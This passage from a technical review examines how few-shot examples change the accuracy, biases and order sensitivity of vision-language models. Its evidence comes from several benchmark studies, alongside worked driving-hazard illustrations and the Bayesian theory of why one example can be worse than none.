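| Sign shape | +4.8 | +7.5 | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | −11.5 | +0.5 | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | −3.4 | +7.8 | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

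Colour and shape provide the best evidence that examples can weaken a prior bias. The same six colours and the same six shapes are correct answers in both the conflicting and the ordinary pictures. A model that simply answered "red" more often would get more red tigers right but would also call more orange tigers red. Such a shift can't explain the results of the 235B model, which gained 16 to 19 points on conflicting pictures without losing accuracy on ordinary ones.

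The 235B model's largest gain, on the direction task, is harder to interpret. In that task, objects face up or down in every conflicting picture and front, back, left or right in every ordinary one. A model that rarely answers "up" or "down" without examples could improve just by giving those answers more often. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the task can't separate the effect of rare directions from that of expectations about particular objects. They argue that if the examples only made the words available, models of every size should have improved, whereas the 8B model got worse. But a small model might fail to benefit from the words for other reasons.

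The losses on ordinary counting pictures are unsurprising given the tail-feather case. Counting legs is difficult for these models, so some of their correct answers about ordinary animals probably came from expectation rather than counting. But the size of the loss is doubtful. The counting task has 110 conflicting pictures and 90 ordinary ones, so the 32B model's changes on the two kinds should combine to an overall gain of about 15 points, but the reported gain is 20.7. The true loss may be smaller, or there may be none.

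### Five model families

Wang and colleagues also tested four other model families. For models with roughly 30 billion parameters, they report overall gains from 9.7 points for Qwen3-VL to 30.3 for Qwen3.5. Some of these figures must be too high. InternVL3.5's reported overall gain is 18.3 points, but it gained no more than 6.2 points on any single task, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

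Weighting the separate task results by the number of pictures gives different gains: about 2 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 3 for InternVL3.5, 10 for Qwen3-VL, 11 for Gemma-4 and 20 for Qwen3.5. All five families still improve, but two only slightly. Part of Qwen3.5's gain also has little to do with expectations. On a simple version of the direction task, with abstract objects, it scored 15% without examples and nearly 100% with 16, so it had probably misunderstood the question or the answer format without them.

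Smaller models sometimes did much worse with examples. With 16 examples, Qwen3.5 4B fell from 64% to 22% on direction and from 95% to 23% on counting plain circles. Its results also varied with the set of examples it received, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points in both tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the length of the prompt is the cause, since 16 or 32 examples with pictures can exceed 100,000 tokens.

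### What the examples contributed

Several checks on Qwen3-VL 32B help to explain the gain in leg counting. The model scored 32.1% without examples and 54.4% with 16. When the team blanked out the pictures in the examples but kept everything else, it scored 28.4%, so the answer format and labels alone did not produce the gain. When the examples showed plain shapes to count instead of animals, it scored 43.5%. About half of the gain therefore required only a demonstration of counting, without animals or broken expectations.

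The other half may have come from the model learning that strange animals are common. Around half of the example pictures contradicted expectations, as did 55% of the counting pictures in the test. Using this as a base rate would justify trusting expectations less in this test, but not in ordinary settings where strange animals are rare. Examples with only ordinary animals would show how much this matters, but the published checks do not include them.

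Wang and colleagues also weakened the expectation directly, without any examples. A multimodal model turns a picture into tokens that each represent a small part of it, and researchers can find words that roughly match what a token represents. The team blocked the tokens that matched the animal's name while the model was answering. Counting accuracy rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, whereas blocking the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2%. On ordinary pictures, blocking the name tokens lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points. For colour, blocking worked slightly better than 16 examples. Recognising the animal was therefore a cause of many errors. Giving 16 examples also reduced attention to the name tokens in all four models examined, and increased attention to tokens that matched the legs or the visible colour.

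Examples could not give a model an ability it lacked. In pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which involve no expectations about animals, examples improved accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15. This fits the team's view that examples help a model use an ability it already has, and suggests they won't help a model notice a hazard it can't see.

### Five examples of an unstated rule

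Examples were much less successful in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. The team combined two or three objects in one image and asked models which option described it best. A dog might fill the top half and a clock the bottom half, or the word "clock" might lie across a picture of a dog. Both answers are defensible, so the choice reveals which feature, or cue, the model prefers. The seven kinds of conflict also included those between foreground and background, between colour channels, and between fine and coarse detail.

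To steer a model toward the bottom half, for instance, the team gave it five random examples in which the correct answer was always the bottom object. None of the example images contained an object from the query. The table shows how often four models chose a particular cue. Values in the last column are 100% minus the other cue's share.

| Model and cue | No examples (%) | Examples favour this cue (%) | Examples favour the other cue (%) |
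|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, bottom half | 51.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B, bottom half | 30.9 | 92.5 | 91.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B, written word | 6.6 | 39.1 | 21.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, pictured object | 56.7 | 83.3 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, written word | 12.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In the last two columns, Gemma-4-E4B's choice of the bottom half rose by the same 44 points whether the examples favoured the bottom or the top. If the examples had taught the rule, the two columns would be far apart. The cause is unknown, but majority-label bias can't explain the rise, because the answers were letters from a shuffled list of 16 options and referred to different objects each time.

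In some cases, the examples had a small effect in the intended direction. Examples that favoured the pictured object over the written word made a difference of 19 points for InternVL3.5-8B, the largest in any two-way conflict. Examples made almost no difference for the cues in colour channels and image frequencies.

The models could follow the rule when the question stated it, although five examples had not been enough. When asked which option best described the top or bottom half of the image, all four models chose the requested half at least 99.9% of the time.

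The team then asked the models to explain the pattern in the examples. Models named the written-word rule in 74–100% of their explanations but chose the written word in only 3–35% of cases. Gemma-4-12B usually identified the top-or-bottom rule but still chose the bottom object. For other cues, models described both objects but did not identify what distinguished the correct one. In one conflict, they did not perceive one of the objects.

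This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between knowing a rule and using it. The request for an explanation revealed that a rule existed and let the models write at length, whereas the main test required an immediate, single-letter answer. Models might do better if they wrote down the rule before answering.

### Reversed answers in 2024

In an earlier experiment, reported in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models eight example yes-or-no questions about images, with the answers reversed. A model that adopted the reversal would score below 50% against the true answers. Here too, random examples did not make the models adopt it, and neither did examples whose images resembled the query's. When the wording of the examples resembled the query's, the six open models (4 to 80 billion weights) all fell well below 50%, but GPT-4o kept giving true answers.

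The open models may have copied answers from similar examples rather than overcome their expectations. If similarly worded questions usually have the same true answer, a model can appear to follow the reversal rule without understanding it, by repeating the reversed answer from a similar example. GPT-4o's behaviour is also ambiguous. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may have recognised the reversal but declined to give false answers because of its safety training.

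Their test of unanswerable questions has a different problem, which is that it doesn't measure how often a model refuses questions it could answer. With eight random examples, the rate at which IDEFICS1-80b correctly said it could not answer rose from 2% to 60%. Half the pool that the examples came from was answerable, but all 500 test questions were unanswerable. A model that had simply become more likely to say "I don't know" would score better on this test, no matter how many answerable questions it had also begun to refuse.

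### Why the recent results differ

Wang and colleagues attribute earlier failures, including one that Vo's team reported, to too few examples and too little variety in the examples' answers. That could explain part of the difference from the steering results, since those experiments used only five examples. Larger models in the Princeton study were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. But the steering team did not try more than five, and the Princeton team did not test whether unbalanced labels would have removed its gains.

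Model size is the better-supported explanation, because both studies tested Gemma-4-E4B. In the Princeton tests, with 16 balanced examples, its accuracy changed by less than half a point on counting, colour and shape, rose 5.7 points on direction and fell 9.2 on spatial relations. Its overall accuracy fell by about one point, while the 31B version gained 11. More examples and balanced labels therefore did not improve the small model's overall accuracy. The steering team tried examples only on models with up to 12 billion weights, so its results do not show that the larger models would have failed.

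The tasks also differ in how much the examples have to convey. "How many legs does this animal have?" has one correct answer, so the examples only need to get the model to look at the image. "Which option best describes the image?" doesn't specify whether to choose the top or the bottom, so only the examples can convey that preference.

One of the Princeton checks suggests that large models can sometimes do this too. The team replaced the object's name in the question with "target object", so that only the examples could show which object was meant. On the direction task, 16 examples raised Gemma-4 31B from 16% to 92%, but the E4B version only from 17% to 29%. Here the models had to learn which object to look at, which may be easier than learning a preference between two equally visible objects. Still, the result suggests that model size matters more than whether the question states the rule.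 Running the 31B model on the steering images with 16 examples would test this directly.

Neither team tested a decision about danger, and both counted every error equally. A model that relied less on its expectation of a clear road might notice more unexpected hazards, but it might also brake for more shadows. The edited pairs of traffic lights and helmets would suit such a test because they include a check on whether the model saw the hazard, but Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues gave their models no solved examples.

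## Comparisons of how examples are chosen and ordered

A developer with a few thousand labeled examples can fit only a handful in a prompt. The method for choosing them also determines the mix of labels the model sees, and often no one checks that mix.

| Method | How it picks examples | Mix of labels the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Draws from the pool without looking at the query | The pool's mix on average, but a small draw can be lopsided |
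| Retrieval by similarity | Takes the cases most like the query | The mix among the query's look-alikes, so it changes with each query |
| Class-balanced choice | Takes equal numbers for each answer | Equal shares, whatever the base rate |
| Group-balanced choice | Takes equal numbers from each group of people | Equal shares only if the method balances labels too |
| Expert choice | A specialist picks cases that demonstrate the task | Whatever the specialist finds instructive |

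Retrieval usually converts each image into a list of numbers and selects the examples whose lists are closest to the query's. Because images that look alike often share a label, the shift from the labels in the log-odds rule usually favors the query's correct answer, whereas with random or class-balanced selection the shift is unrelated to that answer.

A model that repeated the most common label among its retrieved examples would therefore do quite well. It would even have a respectable d′ without using the query itself, because the retriever used the query to choose the examples. A higher d′ is then no longer good evidence that the model interprets images better. A useful check is to compare the model with a majority vote over the labels of the same retrieved examples.

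### Retrieval against a plain vote

*What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* tested retrieved examples in 2024 with IDEFICS, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Retrieval improved the model's classification scores by 10% to 50%, but a similarity-weighted vote over the examples' labels did about as well. Balancing the labels among the examples made both the model and the vote less accurate, as one would expect if the gains came from the uneven labels. Replacing the pictures in the retrieved examples with random ones hurt performance only a little, but replacing the answers hurt it a lot.

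On open questions about images, IDEFICS repeated the last example's answer exactly in 12% of cases, not counting "yes" and "no". Repeating that answer might have been sensible because the retriever had put the most similar example last, but the model still favoured recent answers over those of the most similar examples when the researchers reversed the order.

Some newer models do more than vote. Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models*, tested 11 small open models on photographs of ten classes, such as burns, cuts and pressure wounds. The test had 250 images, 25 per class, and each few-shot prompt had ten examples. A similarity-weighted vote scored 70.8%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the models:

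| Model | No examples | Random examples | Retrieved examples | Retrieved examples, images the vote got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.8 | 65.2 | 86.8 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 58.0 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.4 | 64.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 31.6 | 45.6 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 28.0 | 32.4 | 70.4 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 12.8 | 19.6 | 32.8 | 24.7 |

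The top three models beat the vote by 13 to 16 points, so they weren't just counting labels. On the 73 images where the vote was wrong (last column), each model in the table was about as accurate as it had been on the whole test with random examples. Ten of the 11 models fit this pattern to within about five points. A model would behave this way if it combined the labels of the look-alikes with its own reading of the query, and relied on that reading when the labels were misleading.

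Combining the two is useful even if the model gets no better at assessing wounds. The model could still have improved in ways these figures don't show, because the images the vote gets wrong are probably harder than average. The smallest model copied poorly and was right on only 36% of the images where the vote was right.

Retrieval matters less when the prompt contains many examples. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit promotion, retrieval beat random selection at almost every number of examples, but its lead shrank from about 32 examples onward. A large random sample is more likely to include relevant examples.

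### Five look-alikes and one dangerous detail

Retrieval can mislead a model when the images most like the query have a different answer. In *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a retriever that compared whole images returned too many Myrtle Warblers for a photograph of a Magnolia Warbler, and the model answered "Myrtle Warbler". Retrieval can also select a narrow range of examples. In *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026), it picked only very similar faces for a photograph of an eight-year-old, such as those of other young children.

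On a road, the deciding detail may be far smaller than a bird's markings. In an invented example, a car drives down the same street every day, and its pool of solved cases holds hundreds of photographs of that street, nearly all labelled "safe". Today a child's shoes are visible under a parked van. The shoes barely affect how similar the whole images are, so the retriever returns five photographs of the same street and van, all labelled "safe".

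Suppose the model has a prior bias of −0.5 and each example shifts its log-odds of "danger" by 0.4 toward the example's own label. The shoes add 1.8 to the log-odds. On other days, the van casts an odd shadow that looks slightly like a child and adds 0.8.

| Examples in the prompt | Shift | Sum with the child's shoes | Sum with the odd shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.3, right | +0.3, false alarm |
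| Five look-alikes, all "safe" | −2.0 | −0.7, missed danger | −1.7, right |
| Four "safe" look-alikes and one "danger" | −1.2 | +0.1, right | −0.9, right |

Suppose that, out of 100 trips, a child's shoes are visible on two, only the shadow appears on ten, and the street is plainly empty on the rest. Without examples, the model detects the child both times but raises ten false alarms, so its accuracy is 90%. With five look-alike examples, its accuracy rises to 98% because it raises no false alarms, even though it misses the child both times.

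The last row of the table resembles the remedy that Xiong and colleagues propose. Their method prompts the model to identify the attributes that decide the answer and to describe the query with one of them changed, then retrieves a real image that fits the description. With half of the 32 examples chosen this way, Gemma3-4B's accuracy on bird species rose from 65% to 72%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 82%, so the method may help mainly on subjects where a model is weak. In the same experiments, ordinary retrieval did worse than random choice for both Qwen models on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs.

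Contrasting examples do not always close the gap in accuracy between typical and unusual cases. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on medical images of typical and unusual anatomy. For 170 image-question pairs, the prompt included one typical and one unusual example of the same question, in random order, but the gap remained.

### Examples that medical experts chose

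A specialist might choose better examples than random selection or a similarity score would. In *SMMILE* (Rabow, Kim and colleagues, 2025), nine doctors and two medical students built 111 problems, each with a query and 2 to 19 examples (3.65 on average). They were told to choose examples with the same or a similar question and varied images. Fifteen models then answered in free text. Llama 3.3 70B, a text model, judged whether each answer was correct, and clinicians also graded the answers.

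In a separate multiple-choice version, the options came from the answers in the examples. The table shows five of the models, with scores in per cent without and then with examples:

| Model | Free text, model as judge | Free text, clinicians | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.56 → 49.88 | 33.33 → 43.24 | 49.74 → 58.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 25.27 → 41.79 | 21.62 → 32.43 | 51.76 → 49.97 |
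| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 31.84 → 40.66 | 36.94 → 33.33 | 55.04 → 30.30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.18 → 36.17 | 39.19 → 44.14 | 56.10 → 42.01 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 21.65 → 10.19 | 22.52 → 10.81 | 0 → 0 |

Rabow and colleagues report an average gain of 8 points under the model judge, but the average gain calculated from the scores they publish for the 15 models is 6.7 points. The average gain in the clinicians' grades is only 4.2 points. The team suspects that the judge was too lenient toward answers that matched the examples' format and phrasing but were not clinically adequate.

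Seven models given examples scored below 27.86%, the score for picking one of the examples' answers at random. The scores have standard errors of three to five points, so only LLaVA-Med was clearly worse than the random pick. Still, a model that had learned from expert examples should beat a random pick easily.

The examples may have raised free-text scores mainly by showing models the vocabulary of the expected answers. Without examples, a model answering in free text has no sample answer, such as "Epidural hematoma, left", to indicate which terms to use or how much detail to give. The multiple-choice version already lists the possible answers, and there adding examples lowered the scores of 11 models and raised those of only three.

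Majority-label bias would also have lowered scores on this benchmark. In the multiple-choice version, always giving the most common answer among the examples scores 24%, compared with 36% for a random pick. Five of the smaller models scored between 22% and 27% with examples, about what following the majority would produce. Counting how often their answers matched the majority would show whether they followed it.

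Adding one unrelated case to each prompt lowered the average score of nine open models from 24.92% to 22.65%, or to 22.55% when the case came from the same medical specialty. The second drop is 2.4 points, or 9.5% of the original score. The paper's summary describes this as a loss of "up to 9.5%", although 9.5% is the average loss, not the maximum. LLaVA-Med, which fell from 10.19% to 1.88%, accounts for well over a third of the loss, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose.

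### Copying and learning in the order effect

The order of examples had a large effect on scores in SMMILE. In 69 of the problems, at least one example had the same answer as the query, and Rabow and colleagues rearranged the examples to control where that answer appeared. Scores were up to 71 percentage points higher when it appeared in the last example rather than earlier, and up to 47 points lower when it appeared in the first example rather than later. The direction of these effects was the same in all nine models tested.

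This comparison can't separate learning from copying. A program that always repeated the last answer would score 100% when the last example matched the query and 0% when it didn't. Suppose that a model copies the last answer in a share r of cases. In the rest, it answers in a way that doesn't depend on order and is right with probability a. Its accuracy is then

r + (1 − r)a

when the last example has the right answer, and

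(1 − r)a

when it doesn't. The difference is exactly r, however good or bad the model is at medicine. On this reading, the model with the 71-point difference copied the last answer in about 71% of cases.

Alternatively, models may make better use of examples near the end of the prompt, so a relevant example helps more there. The models' errors could help distinguish this explanation from copying, since a model that copies will often give the last example's answer when it makes a mistake. A more direct test would change the last example's label but keep its picture.

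The 47-point loss partly reflects the same effect, because when the only example that matches the query comes first, the last one does not match. Deliberately putting the right answer last requires knowing it, but retrieval that puts the most similar case last has a similar effect. Copying then gives the right answer on ordinary queries but fails on exactly those that differ from similar cases in one important respect.

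### Examples from a different dataset

If a model learns a method from examples, the method should carry over to similar questions from another source. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two sets of questions about images: OK-VQA, which requires general knowledge, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in the image. When the examples and the query came from the same set, adding examples steadily improved the accuracy of OpenFlamingo, an older open model. When they came from different sets, adding examples often left accuracy flat or lowered it, and randomly chosen examples gave higher accuracy than retrieved ones.

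Answer format explains at least part of this. The scoring required an exact match, so OpenFlamingo lost credit for correct answers that had two words where the answer key had one. Unlike examples from the same set, examples from another set can show the wrong format. Newer models, with more forgiving scoring, gave mixed results, and some did better with examples from the other set.

Huang and colleagues then added written reasoning to the examples. Some of their models had training to reason before answering, and examples that showed only an answer clashed with that habit. The clearest case is LLaVA-CoT on M³CoT, a set of questions that take several steps:

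| Examples | Answers only (%) | Reasoning and answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.26 | 54.62 |
| 2 | 51.42 | 53.62 |
| 4 | 44.26 | 52.29 |
| 8 | 42.28 | 50.99 |

With eight examples, reasoning raised LLaVA-CoT's score by 8.71 points, the largest gain in the comparison. This undid much of the harm the examples had caused, but the model still scored below the 56.26% it achieved with no examples.

Across three sets of reasoning questions and 14 models or model settings, the best few-shot score beat the zero-shot score in only 15 of 42 comparisons. Even this count favors few-shot prompting, because each few-shot score is the best of up to four prompt lengths. On OK-VQA, however, examples helped in ten of 12 comparisons, so the paper's conclusion that current models "barely learn" is a little too broad. Improving the reasoning in the examples, by removing those with wrong answers or supplying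 correct explanations, sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

For models that reason, retrieval also tended to do worse than random choice. Huang's team suggests that two similar pictures can call for different reasoning, so the retrieved explanations don't form a coherent lesson. This may also help explain why retrieval had no general advantage over random choice in FewMMBench's everyday-image tests.

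### Explaining unusual scenes

*Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether retrieval helps with scenes that defy expectations. Its benchmark has 1,015 pairs of an image and an outcome, such as an image of a backpack on a bench paired with an arrest, and the model has to write an explanation connecting them. GPT-4o compared each explanation with a reference written by a person and polished by GPT-4o. The score is the share of comparisons that the model won.

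Son and colleagues report that retrieval beat random choice in 12 of 14 combinations of model and task, but their published scores put retrieval ahead in only nine when averaged over prompts with one, three and five examples. When each prompt length is counted separately, retrieval scores higher in 25 comparisons, ties in two and scores lower in 15, with an average lead of about two points.

In a small check, human judges favoured retrieval more strongly than GPT-4o did. They compared 50 of Phi-4's explanations per task with the references. On the task with odd-looking images, they preferred Phi-4's explanation in 12% of cases with five random examples and in 32% with five retrieved ones. GPT-4o's figures for the same two conditions were 63% and 62%. Given this disagreement, a two-point lead in GPT-4o's scores is very weak evidence of a real difference.

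The task also has no fixed set of answers, so retrieval can supply a similar explanation to imitate but not the right label to copy. This may be why the advantage of retrieval was so much smaller than for birds and wounds.

### Balancing patient groups

Xu and colleagues showed in *BiasICL* that models pick up accidental links between patient groups and labels. Group-balanced choice tries to remove such links from the prompt. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, compared it with other methods on glaucoma, an eye disease. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, eight examples per prompt and a test set of 1,000 patients. Each gap below is the difference in accuracy between the group the model served best and the one it served worst, in percentage points:

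| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap | Race gap | Ethnicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 64.9 | 5.14 | 11.33 | 13.18 |
| Random | 65.0 | 4.14 | 5.56 | 8.53 |
| Similarity | 65.3 | 3.21 | 4.15 | 15.03 |
| One case from each of eight clusters | 64.7 | 1.81 | 3.63 | 12.70 |
| Group-balanced | 66.4 | 3.73 | 7.09 | 6.42 |

The group-balanced method has the smallest average gap, 5.75 points, slightly below the 6.08 points for random choice. It has the smallest ethnicity gap and the largest race gap of the four methods that use examples. The accuracies are too close to rank, because each has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

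The ethnicity gaps are probably very noisy. In the random draws, the shares of the largest and smallest of the three ethnic groups differed by 86 percentage points, so the smallest group made up less than 5%. If the test set has a similar mix, that group has fewer than 50 patients, and its accuracy has a standard error of about seven points. In that case, the only difference between methods in that column that might be reliable is the one between 15.03 and 6.42.

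Li and colleagues argue that unbalanced examples cause the gaps, because the two are correlated across methods and patient attributes. Small groups alone could produce the same correlation, because they make the examples look unbalanced and also make the measured gap larger by chance.

The group-balanced method also balances the labels, with four positive and four negative cases in every prompt, so its effect could come from balanced labels rather than balanced groups. Testing prompts with balanced labels but randomly chosen patients would settle this. A more basic problem is that the paper reports the same results, 65.3% accuracy with gaps of 3.21 and 4.15, for similarity retrieval in its main table and for the group-balanced method in another table. Until this is explained, the comparison is weak evidence for any of the methods.

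### Reporting the spread

Findings differ on how much the order of examples matters. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which order alone changed accuracy by tens of percentage points. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* shuffled eight well-chosen examples and found almost no change in the average result.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that, in language models, reordering 12 examples left the average margin between answers unchanged but shifted the margin by more than one unit of log-odds in half of the prompts. A shift that large can reverse a close verdict, so a safety test should report how many verdicts change with the order, along with the average.

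Results also depend on whether the examples are fixed or redrawn for each image. Martvel and colleagues drew new random examples for every image, which averages out the effect of any one set. A single fixed prompt lacks this averaging, and safety scores in the SIA experiments varied more with this method. Tests should use the same method of choosing examples as the finished system.

Retrieval returns the same examples for a query every time, so repeating a run doesn't show how much the results depend on chance. Varying the pool of examples can show this. Martvel's team repeated its tests on five random subsets of the pool at each of three sizes.

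A reasonable design would test a fixed prompt with ten draws of examples, each in four orders. Reordering doesn't change the labels or pictures, so any difference in results between orders comes from position alone. Differences between draws also reflect the labels and pictures. Studies should report the mean, spread and worst result, separately for missed dangers and false alarms. Two prompts can both miss 10% of dangers on average, while one ranges from 8% to 12% across draws and the other from 2% to 30%.

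## A theory of why one example can be worse than none

In several tests, models did worse with one example than with none, then regained some accuracy as the number of examples grew. One theory is that a single example can mislead the model about which task it is supposed to do. Accuracy could then drop even if the model reads images as well as before.

### Guessing the task from the examples

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a model trained to predict text has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. A biography usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that identifies a text as a biography predicts the next word better. A prompt that pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian" shows part of the same pattern, so the model can complete "Marie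 Curie was" with "Polish".

In the theory, the model behaves as if it weighs several tasks it might be facing:

P(answer | query, examples) = Σₜ P(answer | query, t) × P(t | query, examples)

Here t is a task, the first factor is the probability of the answer if t is the right task, and the second is the weight on t. After each example, Bayes' rule updates the weights by multiplying each task's weight by the probability of the example under that task, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of sum to describe their peacock experiments, where recalling an animal's usual number of legs competes with counting the visible ones.

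Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, such a model makes as few errors as possible, provided that the right task is among those it learned and each example carries enough information about that task to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's odd layout. The layout is odd because ordinary biographies don't jump from "German" to "Gandhi". The team also trained small models on an invented language. Accuracy generally rose with more examples, but in one version it fell at first and could then recover. They suspected the odd layout caused the initial drop.

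### Retrieving a familiar task and learning a new one

In this theory, examples can either help the model identify a task it has already learned (task retrieval) or teach it a new rule (task learning). Retrieval can work with a single example. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), one example raised a language model's accuracy on a knowledge task from 0 to 70%, and more examples added little. On a categorisation task, the model needed more than seven examples to pass 80%.

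In an arithmetic test, GPT-4 shifted from retrieving a familiar task to learning a new one as it saw more examples. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, gave it problems with an unknown operator, where the right answer was always one more than the ordinary sum. With two examples, GPT-4 gave the ordinary sum 66% of the time and followed the new rule 4% of the time. With 16 examples, it gave the ordinary sum 15% of the time and followed the new rule 83% of the time. The first examples had led it to retrieve ordinary addition, which was close to the new rule but wrong.

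In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, random labels had barely hurt accuracy. Lin and Lee also extended those experiments to larger numbers of examples. If random labels only help a model retrieve a familiar task, they should start to do harm once the model begins learning from them. Errors did start to rise, after far fewer examples than with correct labels.

A model probably already knows how to find a hazard on the road, so examples only need to help it retrieve that task. It has to learn the rule in DriveAnswer, with its thresholds of 8 and 20 metres, from the examples themselves. Five photographs might be plenty for retrieving a known task but far too few for learning this rule.

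### A proof that error can rise first

Lin and Lee use the term "early ascent" for error that rises and then falls as examples are added to a prompt. Their proof is for an idealised model that predicts numbers.

A task in their setting consists of μ, the centre of the inputs, and w, the rule that turns an input x into a label y = ⟨w, x⟩ plus noise. The training tasks come in clusters, each centred on its own pair (μₘ, wₘ), and the model learns to predict labels with the lowest possible squared error. The examples in the prompt come from a task (μ*, w*), and their labels have no noise. The vectors μₘ, wₘ, μ* and w* all have length 1.

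The best-matching familiar task, α, is the one that minimises

‖μₘ − μ*‖² / 2σₓ² + E[⟨wₘ − w*, x⟩²] / 2σᵧ²

The first term measures how badly a task fits the example inputs, and the second how badly it fits their labels. σₓ and σᵧ are the amounts of noise in the training inputs and labels. (The published formula writes out the expectation with an extra factor, the number of dimensions, in one term. This makes no difference in one dimension.)

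Let R(k) be the expected squared error after k examples, and let R_α be the error from relying entirely on α's rule. Theorem 5.2 states:

If R(0) < R_α, and the tasks within each training cluster are similar enough, then R(k) > R(0) for some k ≥ 1.

Some number of examples is worse than none if the familiar task that best matches the examples is a worse guide than the model's starting mixture of tasks. In the proof, each cluster is so tight that the examples can only change the weights. With enough examples, nearly all the weight goes to α, and the error approaches R_α.

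The theorem does not prove that one example is enough to do harm, or that the error falls again. The recovery follows from a separate upper bound on the error, which eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/(δ²k²), where k is the number of examples and δ is the variance of the rules within a cluster divided by the variance of the label noise. A small δ makes the early rise in error possible but also delays the guaranteed recovery. Halving δ doubles the number of examples needed to reach the same bound.

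Lin and Lee's one-dimensional case shows how correct examples can mislead a model. The model has learned two equally common tasks, one with inputs centred on +1 and the rule y = −x, and the other with inputs centred on −1 and the rule y = x. The prompt combines inputs around +1 with the rule y = x, so the first task is the wrong one. On average, each example's input adds 2 to the log-odds of the wrong task, and its label subtracts only 1. The query's input also adds 2, so the log-odds start at about 2 and rise by 1 with each example. This puts the weight on the wrong task at 88% with no examples, 95% with one and 98% with two.

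For a driving model, the equivalent might be photographs that resemble a hazard-awareness quiz, where the answer is nearly always "slow down". Even when given a few such photographs with correct labels, the model might still treat the task as that quiz.

In the computed curves, the wrong task gains weight up to about 32 examples before learning takes over. Lin and Lee reproduced the rise and fall in small transformers (the design behind most language models), using a curved rule and then discrete symbols. The rise also occurred with moderate noise in the example labels. But Lin and Lee designed all of these cases to contain a misleading task. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) gives a related explanation of early ascent, in which a model mixes a retrieval method with one that infers the rule from the prompt.

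The evidence from large models is thinner. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The theory predicts this drop and recovery, but the scores don't show that GPT-3 had retrieved a wrong task. Lin and Lee also describe showing GPT-3.5 an English question with its Korean translation, followed by a second English question. The model answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it.

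### A dip and recovery in numbers

An invented driving example shows how a single label can cause a dip. Suppose that the model considers two tasks. It gives a weight of 0.6 to "judge the scene", at which it is 70% accurate, and 0.4 to "answer 'brake' almost always", which is right 34% of the time. If the model follows each task in proportion to its weight, its expected accuracy without examples is

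0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.34 = 0.556

Now the prompt includes one example labelled "brake". This example has probability 0.35 under the first task and 0.95 under the second. Multiplying by the starting weights gives 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, so the weight on judging falls from 0.6 to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.38), or 0.356. This lowers the expected accuracy to 0.468.

A second example, labelled "go", has a probability of 0.65 under the first task and 0.05 under the second. This raises the weight on judging to 0.878 and the expected accuracy to 0.656.

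| Examples | Weight on judging | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| One "brake" | 0.356 | 0.468 |
| One "go" | 0.951 | 0.682 |
| One "brake", one "go" | 0.878 | 0.656 |
| Three "brake", two "go" | 0.927 | 0.674 |
| Four "brake", one "go" | 0.264 | 0.435 |
| Five "brake" | 0.010 | 0.344 |

The model judges scenes with 70% accuracy throughout, and the examples only change how often it does so. If it judged more often, its answers would depend more on the picture, so its d′ and overall accuracy would both rise. A rise in d′ therefore rules out a uniform shift towards one answer, but it doesn't show that the examples taught the model a new skill.

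### When the dip is only bad luck

The first example in this story was a "brake", which is the less common label. If 35% of real scenes call for braking and the tester draws one example at random, the average accuracy is

0.35 × 0.468 + 0.65 × 0.682 ≈ 0.61

That is higher than the 0.556 without examples. With two random examples the average is 0.64, and with five it is 0.68, so there is no dip on average. In this toy model, the dip comes from an unlucky fixed example. A benchmark that drew one example and used it for every query would show a dip about a third of the time.

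More generally, if a Bayesian model's candidate tasks include the right one and the examples are a fair sample from it, they can't, on average, lower the weight the model gives that task. The performance of Lin and Lee's model dips on average because its prompt combines the inputs of one familiar task with the rule of another, so even a typical example shifts weight toward the wrong task.

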